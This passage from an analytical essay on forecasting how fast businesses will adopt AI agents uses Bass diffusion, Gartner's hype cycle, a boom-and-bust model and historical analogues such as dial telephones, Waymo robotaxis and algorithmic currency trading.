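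A product that never takes off can still sell. VR headsets sell in the millions, and Counterpoint Research reports steady demand from businesses and governments. A forecast for agents that pay suppliers could likewise combine a 70 percent chance of the earlier Bass curve, which reaches 244 of 1,000 firms by year 10, with a 30 percent chance that only about 20 firms ever let an agent pay first.

Figures on continued use are the best evidence for updating such probabilities, because first purchases can rise while a product is failing. 3D television is an even clearer example than VR. From 2010, manufacturers built 3D into ordinary televisions, so households often acquired it when they replaced an old set, whether or not they wanted it. Viewers had to put on special glasses and found little to watch. LG and Sony, the last major makers, dropped the feature in 2017. The number of 3D sets in homes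 was a poor measure of demand for 3D, and a survey of how often people put on the glasses would have been more useful.

### How agents differ from headsets

Agents need no new device. A company can add an agent to software its customers already use, so the price of a headset and the discomfort of wearing it don't apply. An agent that books flights is useful even to someone who knows nobody else with an agent, and it can work with many existing websites, whereas headset owners had to wait for developers to make games. These differences make a complete failure of agents less likely than the record of VR would suggest. The large number of companies selling agents also makes failure less likely, if Agarwal and Bayus are right about what drives takeoff.

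Consumer virtual reality is a closer comparison for agents with authority to pay. Some shops may block purchases by agents until enough customers want to buy that way, much as VR developers waited for enough players. A successful demonstration of an agent, like a few minutes in a headset at a trade fair, doesn't show whether someone will rely on it for months. Because vendors can include agents in existing software, the number of people who have one may say little about how many use it, as with 3D televisions.

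Agents that only suggest purchases could become almost universal while agents that pay without approval remain a niche product. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the chance of takeoff separately for each level of authority. To update the estimate for agents that pay, they could follow the people who first let an agent pay in a given month and count how many still do a year later.

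## Judging forecasts based on the hype cycle

Forecasters overestimated virtual reality for a decade. In Gartner's hype cycle, such overestimates are normal and a recovery follows. Gartner put AI agents at the peak of the cycle in 2025, so a forecaster who trusts the cycle would expect a slump and then wide adoption.

### How the curve works

Two Gartner analysts, Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, explain the method, which the firm introduced in 1995. The horizontal axis of their chart shows a technology's maturity. The vertical axis shows its visibility, though Gartner now labels it expectations. The curve has five phases:

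| Phase | What happens | Share of target audience that has adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, often before a usable product exists | Usually none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and the number of vendors grow, but most companies only watch | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials fail, the press loses interest and some vendors close | Under 5% |
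| Slope of enlightenment | Better versions appear and more companies run pilots | Well under 5% at first, rising to about 30% |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption takes off | About 30% at the start |

Expectations level off at the plateau, while adoption is growing at close to its fastest rate. In the earlier Bass example, adoption passes 30 percent of the ceiling about a year and a half before new adoptions peak.

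Gartner's analysts agree on each technology's position on the curve without using a formula. Linden and Fenn explain that analysts rely mainly on the amount of hype in the early phases and give more weight to performance and adoption later. The curve's first rise therefore represents publicity, and the second represents mostly real use.

Gartner also labels each technology by how many years it should take to reach the plateau: under two, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. Another label marks technologies that Gartner expects to become obsolete before they reach it. These labels are the closest thing on the chart to a forecast. If a technology was labeled two to five years in August 2018, about 30 percent of its target audience should have adopted it, or been adopting it, by some date between August 2020 and August 2023.

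### What the curve gets right

Expectations of new technologies often overshoot. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) gives as examples British railway shares in the 19th century and internet companies in the 1990s. Both booms ended in a crash, but the track and fibre-optic cables that investors had paid for supported later growth.

Linden and Fenn advise buyers not to adopt a technology because it is fashionable or abandon it because it has gone out of fashion. This is sensible advice, and a technology planner can use the chart to explain it to an excited or disappointed board. But Linden and Fenn themselves recommend other tools for choosing between a company's own projects.

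The warning against rushing in holds as long as expectations often overshoot, but the strength of the warning against giving up depends on how often technologies recover. Suppose a technology is in the trough and a company can spend $1 million on a project that pays off only if the technology recovers. If recovery is certain, the project is worth funding for any payoff above $1 million. If the chance of recovery is 40 percent, the payoff has to exceed $2.5 million.

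### How often technologies complete the cycle

The Economist tried to measure how often technologies follow the hype cycle by tracing them over time, using Gartner's past placements and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth went through the whole sequence of innovation, excitement, disappointment and widespread adoption. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten did not recover.

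If both figures describe the same technologies, then out of every 100, about 50 entered the trough, and 20 of those recovered while 30 did not. The other 50 never entered it. Some of these succeeded, as cloud computing did, and others presumably faded.

These are rough estimates. The article doesn't give its criteria for widespread adoption, and the technologies' placements on the hype cycle are analysts' impressions. Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor quoted in The Economist, calls these placements "vibe-based data". Some technologies that had not recovered by 2024 may recover later.

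AI use has since grown much faster than the article's sceptical tone suggested. The Economist noted that 5.1 percent of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. By December 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. A change in the survey's wording could explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it. One success doesn't refute a 40 percent recovery rate, but it shows why a forecaster should look at the technology before applying the rate.

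The Economist was extending earlier work by the investor Michael Mullany, who compared two decades of Gartner's charts with later events. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints his review. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, says the predictions held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020) reports that Mullany found many listed technologies disappeared, while some major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream. Smartphones, for instance, first appeared on the slope in 2006, with no earlier peak.

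Mullany had to judge in hindsight which technologies were major, so the review is better evidence that the charts missed major technologies than of any exact success rate. It also suggests that the curve seems convincing because people remember technologies that recovered from a slump and forget the ones that disappeared.

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (2010), Steinert and Leifer examined the two theories that the curve combines, one about hype and one about technology S-curves, and then followed energy and utility technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies. They suggested that researchers could study peaks and disappointments within existing life-cycle models, without necessarily keeping Gartner's curve.

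### Speech recognition and virtual reality

Speech recognition shows how hard it can be to follow one technology from chart to chart. The first and third entries below come from a retrospective by Gartner's analysts, as reported in Virgin Media Business' *to enlightenment and beyond*. The second comes from Linden and Fenn, and the fourth from a Gartner (2018) chart of workplace technology.

| Year | Position of speech recognition |
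|---|---|
| 1995 | On the slope |
| 2003 | On the slope in call centres, in the trough on desktop computers |
| 2005 | Just reaching the plateau |
| 2018 | Up to two years from the plateau |

Speech recognition took ten years to get from the slope to the plateau of Gartner's hype cycle, and 13 years later another chart showed it approaching the plateau again. Gartner could reasonably reply that the charts cover different uses, but then speech recognition as a whole has no single position on the cycle. AI agents as a whole don't have one either if some only suggest payments and others make them.

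Virtual reality has had more than one wave of hype. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed it among technologies that had shrunk to niche uses after earlier hype but might re-emerge. It re-emerged with the headsets of 2016, then stalled again.

Gartner's 2018 charts included two related technologies. Mangles reports in *Gartner Hype Cycle 2018* that augmented reality was at the bottom of the trough, five to ten years from the plateau. CIO Dive reports the same forecast for "immersive workspaces", which had reached less than 1 percent of their target audience. Both forecasts put the plateau between 2023 and 2028. The share for immersive workspaces would need to grow at least 30-fold from its 2018 level to meet the 30 percent threshold, which seems unlikely now that headset sales are falling.

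### Why the curve is hard to score

The hype cycle's vertical axis has no units, so nobody can check how high a peak was or how far expectations fell. A researcher could count news articles, but coverage also falls when a technology becomes ordinary. Gartner predicts only when a technology will reach the plateau, so a technology can stay at the peak for years without contradicting the chart.

Failed technologies can also disappear from later charts, and readers can't tell them apart from ones that succeeded or moved to another chart. BigDATAwire lists eight AI technologies that were on Gartner's 2024 chart of emerging technologies but not the 2025 one. One was generative AI, which Gartner (2024) had described as just past the peak. Another was a group of tools for managing AI's risks, which Gartner had placed at the peak of its separate AI chart only a month earlier. Gartner publishes more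 than 130 charts and picks the emerging technologies from about 2,000 candidates, so leaving one chart doesn't mean a technology has failed.

Linden and Fenn also allow so many exceptions that almost any outcome fits. "Fast-track" technologies skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through hype and disappointment repeatedly, and "ghosts" work but attract too few users. Others become extinct or turn into features of other products. One example of a phoenix in 2003 was "intelligent agents". Today's agents will fit the standard curve if they slump and recover, and one of the exceptions will probably cover any other outcome.

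To test the hype cycle fairly, a forecaster would take every technology on one year's chart, fix its target audience and an adoption threshold, such as 30 percent of that audience, and follow all of the technologies, including those that Gartner later drops. The forecaster could then calculate how often technologies with each label reached the threshold within the predicted time.

### Where Gartner places agents

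In August 2025, Gartner (2025) placed AI agents at the peak of inflated expectations on its AI chart. Its definition of AI agents includes "semiautonomous" software, so an agent that waits for approval can qualify. In September, Gartner (2025) also highlighted AI agents from its emerging-technologies chart.

Gartner published its first chart for agentic AI, its term for agents and the technology around them, in spring 2026. It again put agentic AI as a whole at the peak, with individual technologies spread along the curve. According to the outline of the Chinese edition, Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), an innovation often takes three to five years to go through the cycle, and "some fall off along the way". These statements give no date for a trough.

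Adoption of agents doesn't match the levels that Linden and Fenn described for the hype cycle. They put the peak at a point when almost nobody has adopted, but Gartner's own survey found 17 percent adoption, which is well above that. Zapier's figure for large firms, 71 percent, is far above the 30 percent that marks the plateau. Adoption of agents that pay suppliers without routine review could still be below 5 percent, but Gartner places all agents at a single point on the cycle.

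In *Yes the hype may burst, the future though is agentic*, the blogger dselz (2026) agrees that agents are at the peak of the hype cycle but doubts that a trough will follow, because employees already install agents without asking their IT departments. A security firm found staff using OpenClaw, one such agent, in 22 percent of its customer organizations. Surveys of technology executives could easily miss this use. But the firm counts an organization even if only one curious employee tried the agent, so the figure is weak evidence of lasting use.

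### Will companies cancel 40 percent of their agent projects?

Gartner predicts that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Its reasons are rising costs, unclear value and weak risk controls, according to *2027年AI趋势转向结果* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. An analyst at Gartner's Japanese branch was still presenting the prediction in August 2026, according to *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) in the Japanese trade publication DIGITAL X.

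Whether the prediction looks right could depend on which projects are counted. Suppose companies start 100 projects in 2025, 200 in 2026 and 400 in 2027, and cancel half of each year's projects during the following year. By the end of 2027 they will have cancelled 150 projects. That is 21 percent of all 700, which would make the prediction look wrong, but 50 percent of the 300 started before 2027, which would make it look right.

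To settle the question, a researcher could ask a random sample of firms in early 2028 what happened to each agent project they had started by the end of 2026. The survey would need a rule for projects that a firm paused, merged or moved to another vendor. 虎嗅网 cites an IBM finding that only 25 percent of AI projects deliver the return executives expected, but that doesn't show how many projects ended, because a company can keep a disappointing project running for years.

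According to dselz, such a cancellation rate would put the trough "around the corner". Adoption could still be rapid, however. If a firm runs five projects and each has a 40 percent chance of cancellation, the chance that it cancels all five is only about 1 percent if the decisions are independent. The actual chance would be higher, because a budget cut or a serious accident could end several projects at once. Even so, most firms that try several agents would probably keep at least one.

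### Do 40 percent of business applications contain agents?

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that the share of enterprise applications (business software such as payroll or accounting) with agents for specific tasks would rise from under 5 percent to 40 percent by the end of 2026. If the share follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, going from 5 to 40 percent in 16 months requires a slope of about 1.9 per year. The share would then take about two years to go from 12 to 88 percent, compared with four years in the faster hybrid corn example. Software companies can add a feature to a product for all its customers at once, so growth this fast is possible.

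The prediction has less than four weeks left to run, and surveys of firms can't show whether it came true because they count companies rather than applications. The best evidence would come from taking a fixed list, such as the 500 most widely used business applications in August 2025, and checking on December 31 which ones include an agent that uses tools to complete a task over several steps.

The prediction may well come true if we accept vendors' own labels. It is much less certain under a stricter definition, since dselz reports that Gartner considers only about 130 of the thousands of self-described agent vendors to be real. The forecaster should leave the prediction unscored until someone does the count. Under either definition, it is about what software companies supply, not what customers use.

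The two-year deployment plans in Gartner's survey are easier to score because their deadline is mid-2027. If Gartner asks a similar sample the same question then, the result will show how much executives' plans overstate actual deployment.

### A mathematical model of boom and bust

*Toward a new AI winter?* offers an explanation of booms and busts that is more precise than the hype cycle. An AI winter is a period when interest and funding collapse. The model tracks the supply S of a technology, the unmet demand for it D, and investment I:

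dS/dt = bI − kS

dD/dt = rD(1 − D/U) − αSD

dI/dt = αSD − cI

Investment adds to supply (S) at rate b, and supply decays at rate k. Demand (D) grows at rate r towards a ceiling U, but falls as customers buy the product at rate αSD. Those purchases also attract investment, which fades at rate c. A boom begins when high unmet demand leads to new purchases and investors respond. Their investment raises supply, which uses up demand, and investment then falls until demand recovers.

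For a single product at the paper's chosen settings, supply and investment die out if α is below 0.001. The market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles endlessly if α is higher.

The full model links ten technologies, each connected to five others on average. High demand for related technologies raises a technology's ceiling at a speed set by σ, and the ceiling never falls. With α at 0.001, raising σ from 0.001 to 0.005 turns a steady market into irregular booms and busts. The booms generally get larger, and demand eventually collapses to zero. Even the steady market overshoots before it settles, much as in the hype cycle. But demand in the model doesn't always recover after a slump, and whether it does depends on α and σ.

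Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful for agents. It assumes that all ten technologies share the same growth and investment rates, and that demand returns after each purchase. It also has no variable for expectations. Investment responds to current purchases, so the model leaves out people investing in agents because they expect sales in five years, which is what most people mean by hype.

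Nobody has yet shown that the model can forecast. Its parameters are illustrative, and the main comparison with a real boom is visual. The model's irregular peaks resemble those in 6.1 million transactions between June 2017 and April 2021 in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are digital certificates of ownership. The paper compares these transactions with demand, D, but transactions measure purchases, which correspond to αSD. Many other models could also produce irregular peaks.

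A proper test would fit the model to investment and sales data up to a certain date, predict the following years and compare its errors with those of a simpler model. Even a correct model might not predict when a bust will come, because in the boom-and-bust regime two simulations with almost identical starting demand soon diverge. Small errors in measuring today's demand for agents would therefore eventually ruin the forecast.

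## Choosing past technologies to compare with agents

Researchers have mostly tested consumer products, such as televisions and cameras, as analogues. Closer matches for agents are cases in which people let a machine take over a task with real effects, such as connecting telephone calls, driving taxis or trading currencies.

### A procedure for choosing

The forecaster should choose the analogues before looking at their adoption curves:

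1. Write down the action, the authority level and the population to forecast.
2. List about 20 candidates, including some that stalled or failed.
3. Score the agent and every candidate from 0 to 2 on the five questions below.
4. Keep the five or six candidates whose scores are closest to the agent's, since averaging more added little in the test by Goodwin and colleagues.
5. Collect the adoption curves and use all of them, including any that look wrong.

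| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss from an error? | The adopter | Mostly other people |
| Can someone undo the error? | Easily | No |
| Must a regulator consent? | No | Yes, before use begins |
| Must the adopter reorganize its work? | Hardly at all | Throughout the business |
| Does it need new equipment? | None | A lot |

A score of 1 covers anything in between. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) suggest several candidates for the list, including cash machines, barcode scanners and the American tax agency's switch to computers in the 1960s.

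Suppose the forecast is about agents that pay suppliers without prior approval. The firm using them bears most losses itself. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, and accounting rules limit what the firm may delegate. The firm has to change how some of its staff work, but needs no new equipment. The table scores the agents and three past technologies on these characteristics. Each technology's distance is the sum of the differences between its scores and the agents' scores.

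| Question | Agent that pays suppliers | Automatic telephone switching | Driverless taxis | Algorithmic currency trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Undoing errors | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Regulator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reorganization | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance | – | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Trading is the closest match, but changing one judgement can produce a tie. If the forecaster thinks paying by agent means reorganizing the whole accounts department, the agent's fourth score rises to 2, and trading and telephone switching are both at a distance of 4.

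The closest analogue depends on the agent. An agent that prescribes acne treatments, as in the Utah pilot, might score 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0, because patients bear the harm and the state has to agree. Driverless taxis would then be the closest of the three analogues, at a distance of 3, and the other two would both be at 6.

These scores are rough, and the five questions are untested. Similarity has a poor record of identifying the single best analogue, so scoring is useful mainly because it makes the forecaster commit to a list before the curves can influence the choice.

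### Automatic telephone switching at AT&T

Early telephone users told an operator whom they wanted to call, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American network through its Bell companies, tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it brought no real savings and did not improve service. AT&T did not begin advising its local companies to install it in large cities until 1917. The first Bell dial phones came into use in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

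Dial phones spread fairly quickly once adoption began. Time's *Business* reports that their number rose from 969,000 in 1924 to 1,496,000 in 1925, about 12 percent of all Bell phones. According to Feigenbaum and Gross, the share was 32 percent by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Linear interpolation puts the share at 50 percent in about 1936. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in 1978.

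Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to how many other tasks depended on the operators. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. Callers asked for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. The company also had to replace handsets and directories, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

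Their mathematical model shows why a firm may refuse a machine that does its own task more cheaply. Automating one central task saves α/2 on each activity that depends on it, but the firm loses β, the benefit of doing linked tasks in the same way. If β exceeds α/2, automating that task alone never pays, even if the machine is free. For example, an agent might save $2 of a clerk's time on each invoice but add $3 of work for colleagues whose records assume that a clerk signed off. The firm would do better to change nothing or to redesign the whole process.

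The later delay came mostly from small towns, where operators coped well. Operators in big cities struggled with the number of possible connections, which grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. By 1940, AT&T and other companies had automated at least part of the service in 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the study, but in only 7 percent of those ranked below 500.

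Feigenbaum and Gross point out that state-run telephone services were just as slow to automate as AT&T. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991. This weakens another possible explanation for AT&T's slow pace, that it was a monopoly with few competitors.

In November 1929, partway through the conversion to dial, AT&T vice president Bancroft Gherardi told engineers that more than half of Bell phones would be on dial by 1934, according to Bell Laboratories (1929). The straight-line estimate for 1934 is about 43 percent, so his forecast was probably about two years too early. Gherardi knew the company's construction plans better than any outsider could, but the Depression then halted most new conversions.

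The AT&T curve is also limited as an analogue because one company decided when to convert each exchange, and its customers had to follow. The curve shows how quickly a single large organization finished switching, so it is closer to a measure of the depth of adoption than of its breadth. It would be a better guide to how fast a bank hands its payments to agents than to how many banks start using them.

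### Driverless cars

Between 2015 and 2018, several companies expected driverless cars within a few years. In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In 2016 Ford announced that it would be mass-producing a fully autonomous car for ride-hailing by 2021, and Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2018 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, ordered up to 20,000 Jaguars and said the cars could serve a million trips a day.

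None of this happened on time. Teslas still needed a supervising driver at the end of 2017. Human drivers still carried almost all of Lyft's passengers in 2021, and Ford closed its self-driving venture the following year. All four companies had cars, rides or shares to sell, and people remember these forecasts partly because they failed. The forecasts are therefore better evidence of the risk of relying on a company's own schedule than of how accurate forecasters are in general.

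Waymo is now a substantial business, giving more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is about 71,000 a day, or 7 percent of the million daily rides that Waymo described in 2018. If every American took just one car trip a day, the total would be about 2.4 billion a week, and Waymo's share would be 0.02 percent.

Driverless cars were delayed at first mainly because the technology was not ready. Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public in Phoenix until October 2020. Its safety record has since become much stronger. The company calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

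Permission to use autonomous vehicles has grown more slowly than their capabilities. Waymo had driven autonomously on freeways for years before it began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. A year later, it offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Regulation doesn't explain all of the gap, because Waymo itself was cautious.

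Then Waymo lost that permission because of one type of mistake. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped driverless freeway rides across the country. The state called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May, then gradually resumed them from late July.

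The construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they don't appear in the crash statistics. The state was still being reasonable, because an average over 270 million miles contains little information about how the cars behave around road workers on a freeway, and the same mistake had returned after Waymo tried to fix it. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so the older miles were driven by a somewhat different system. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand.

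An agent could lose authority in the same way. Suppose clerks make errors in 0.5 percent of payments and an agent in 0.1 percent, but the agent's errors all come from one trick that a fraudster can repeat. A finance director might sensibly take away the agent's authority to pay new suppliers, even though it makes a fifth as many errors as the clerks. Other firms that use the same agent would probably do the same within days. Even a Bass model with an abandonment rate can't produce such a sudden fall, because it spreads departures evenly over time.

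Withdrawal can be partial. Waymo kept giving rides on city streets, and California will lift the ban when the company shows it has corrected the problem. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's main rival, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the state believed the company had withheld video of the accident. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, ended funding for the taxi business in December 2024.

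### Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides when to buy or sell and sends the orders itself. It acts without human approval because the opportunities often last less than a second. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud et al., 2014) studied EBS, an electronic platform where banks trade currencies. Computers began trading there in the second half of 2003. By the end of 2007, they were involved in nearly 60 percent of trading between the euro and the dollar.

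That figure counts a trade if a computer is on either side of it. If programs make up a share a of all buyers and sellers, and buyers and sellers are matched at random, the share of trades involving at least one program is 1 − (1 − a)². That share reaches 60 percent when a is only about 37 percent. So on the stricter measure, the share of buyers and sellers, computers had not yet reached half of the market.

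Even so, this was much faster than telephone switching. The currency market was already electronic, so a program could use the same prices and send the same kind of order as a human trader. A bank could start with small sums. If the program lost money, the bank bore most of the loss and saw it within hours.

Serious failures did occur in other automated markets. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash." On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders, costing the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators responded to the flash crash with trading pauses and, also in 2010, required brokers to have automatic limits on orders. They did not require a person to approve each trade, because that would have ended automated trading.

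For agents, the equivalent of those limits would be a cap on each payment and on the daily total. Such caps work best when the firm that sets them also bears the loss. They would help less with a medical agent, because a few bad prescriptions can do permanent harm.

### When did agents start?

A Bass forecast needs a launch date, but products often exist for years before they sell in large numbers. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) measured this gap for 32 household products in the United States, counting from the last patent before launch to the first year of substantial sales. The gap averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher.

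Products with a longer gap tended to have a lower p (correlation −0.41) and to take longer to get from launch to peak sales (correlation 0.68). The link with q was weak and could have been due to chance. Kohli and colleagues suggest that whatever holds a product back before launch, such as the need for new habits or for other products to go with it, often continues to do so afterwards.

The dishwasher had both the longest gap and the latest peak, 49 years after launch. Without it, the correlation between the gap and the time to peak falls from 0.68 to 0.54, which is still substantial. All 32 products succeeded, though, so the study can't show whether a long gap also makes failure more likely.

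Knowing the gap improved early forecasts. When Kohli and colleagues combined a few years of sales data with averages from similar products, the forecasts missed by 33.1 percent on average. Adding the gap reduced the error to 26.1 percent.

A forecaster could date the start of agents' spread to March 2023, when the open-source program AutoGPT let a language model plan and carry out its own steps, or to January 2025, when OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. Agents that make payments without approval were not in substantial use at either date.

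A two-year difference in the assumed launch date has a large effect on the forecast. With the p of 0.03 and q of 0.38 from the earlier example, a launch at the start of 2023 implies that 23 percent of eventual adopters have adopted by the end of 2026, and 65 percent by the end of 2030. A launch at the start of 2025 implies 9 percent and 44 percent by the same dates.

The forecaster can avoid choosing a launch date by measuring time from 10 percent adoption for agents and every analogue. The forecaster still has to estimate separately when agents will reach 10 percent, and the gap found by Kohli and colleagues helps with that. If capable agents have existed since 2025 and few firms let them make payments by 2030, the forecaster should lower p as well as move the launch date.

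### How much the choice of analogue matters

Telephone switching took about 11 years to go from 10 to 50 percent. Currency trading took about three years to make the same rise, assuming it followed a straight line from zero in mid-2003 to 60 percent at the end of 2007. An S-curve would probably give a slightly shorter time.

Driverless taxis have not reached 10 percent of car trips, so any figure for them is an extrapolation. Waymo's weekly rides doubled from about a quarter of a million in April 2025 to half a million in November 2026. If all driverless rides grew at that rate along a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, they would reach 10 percent of car trips in about 2041 and 50 percent about five years later. The freeway bans are a good reason to doubt that growth will be this smooth.

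The last two columns below assume that 10 percent of firms let agents pay suppliers without prior approval in 2028, and that adoption then follows a logistic curve at the same speed as each past technology.

| Analogue | From launch to 10% | From 10% to 50% | Firms in 2031 | Firms reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic currency trading | 1–2 years | About 3 years | 50% | 2031 |
| Driverless taxis, extrapolated | About 20 years | About 5 years | 29% | 2033 |
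| Automatic telephone switching | 6 years | About 11 years | 17% | 2039 |

Changing only the past technology used for comparison moves the forecast date for 50 percent adoption by eight years. The time needed to reach 10 percent varies even more, and agents that pay first probably still have that part of the curve ahead of them. Leaving out driverless taxis because their curve is incomplete would remove the only one of the three technologies whose adoption has stayed low for years.

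The speeds aren't perfectly comparable either. The telephone figures include the Depression, and Gherardi's forecast, made before its worst years, implied nine years instead of 11. The shares also measure different things (phones, car trips and trades), and none is a share of firms.

### Can a forecaster pick an analogue to suit the conclusion?

Forecasters can choose a past technology that fits what they already expect of agents, such as telephone switching for a slow spread or trading for a rapid takeover. Both comparisons sound convincing because the pace of change had real causes in each case. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, already uses switchboards this way. It calls them "an instructive case" for technology adoption and draws a parallel with AI.

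Feigenbaum and Gross studied the switchboard because its automation took so long, so the case can show how linked tasks delay automation but not how often they do. They mention hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics as technologies that spread quickly because they required little else to change. AI may spread quickly in some uses and slowly in others. Feigenbaum and Gross cite fraud detection in payments as a use that fits into existing work, while other uses require a company to redesign its whole system.

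Fixing the list and the scores in advance removes only some of the freedom to choose. Most people know that smartphones spread fast, and this can influence their scores. The forecaster can ask two other people to score short descriptions with the names removed, and ask someone who expects the opposite result to add candidates to the list. The published forecast should include the rejected candidates and their scores, so that readers can see whether a small change would have led to their inclusion.

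It also helps to repeat the forecast, leaving out one analogue at a time. The three speeds in the table average just over six years, which puts the 50 percent date in 2034. Leaving out telephone switching moves that date to 2032, and leaving out trading moves it to 2036. With five or six analogues, the date should move less. If leaving one out still shifts it by several years, the forecaster should publish both dates and explain why that analogue might or might not apply.

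## Deciding whether agents will spread faster than past technologies

The three analogues in the previous section took about three to 11 years to go from 10 to 50 percent. Some researchers expect agents to spread at the slow end of that range, or even more slowly, wherever mistakes are dangerous. Others think agents differ so much from earlier machines that the old curves will mislead forecasters. A forecaster has to weigh these views before setting q and the ceiling.

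### The case for slow spread

The best-known argument for slow spread is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing a method, such as a language model, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Methods can advance within months while adoption takes decades, because people must learn new habits, firms must reorganize and legislators must change laws.

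In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches each stage with a way of measuring it. Benchmarks measure methods, studies of how much a tool helps people measure products, surveys measure early adoption, and economic statistics measure the final stage, in which organizations adapt. On this view, a record benchmark score is evidence only about methods.

The essay argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool from Epic, a medical-records company, that warns hospitals about sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. After such failures, hospitals and regulators have good reason to wait for evidence from real use.

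Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For instance, even if an agent learned to pay invoices perfectly, a rule might still require a manager to sign each payment. They also think AI's abilities are easier to predict than its social effects. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026 was accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its effects on society. That should make forecasters less confident in predictions of both slow and fast adoption.

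Developers also need to see their agents fail in real use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss travel-booking agents, whose developers have to wait for data from real bookings, but travellers may not want to be the ones whose trips go wrong. Driverless cars faced the same problem.

People who expect agents to spread slowly often cite *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by the economic historian Paul David. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which let owners build single-storey factories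 and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Few owners would scrap a usable building to do this, so fast-growing industries that were building new factories anyway switched early.

A company that adds an agent to its accounts department but keeps every form and signature is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with one large electric motor but kept its old layout. The company has adopted agents, but most of the benefit depends on changes it hasn't made.

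Radiology could be a current example of AI being used widely but given little authority. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. Yet it has hired 55 percent more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training them. The hiring fits this pattern, but it's weak evidence because a hospital also needs more radiologists when it does more scans.

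*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair because every S-curve starts slowly, so forecasters can't infer from a slow start how fast the middle will be.

### The case for fast spread

To electrify, factory owners had to buy motors and put up new buildings, whereas most people get agents through software they already have. A vendor can change what those agents do overnight, as Anthropic did when it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. A motor bought in 1900 stayed as it was, but a firm that subscribes to an agent gets a better one every few months. The firm can therefore refuse to let the agent make payments at first and reconsider a few months later without buying anything.

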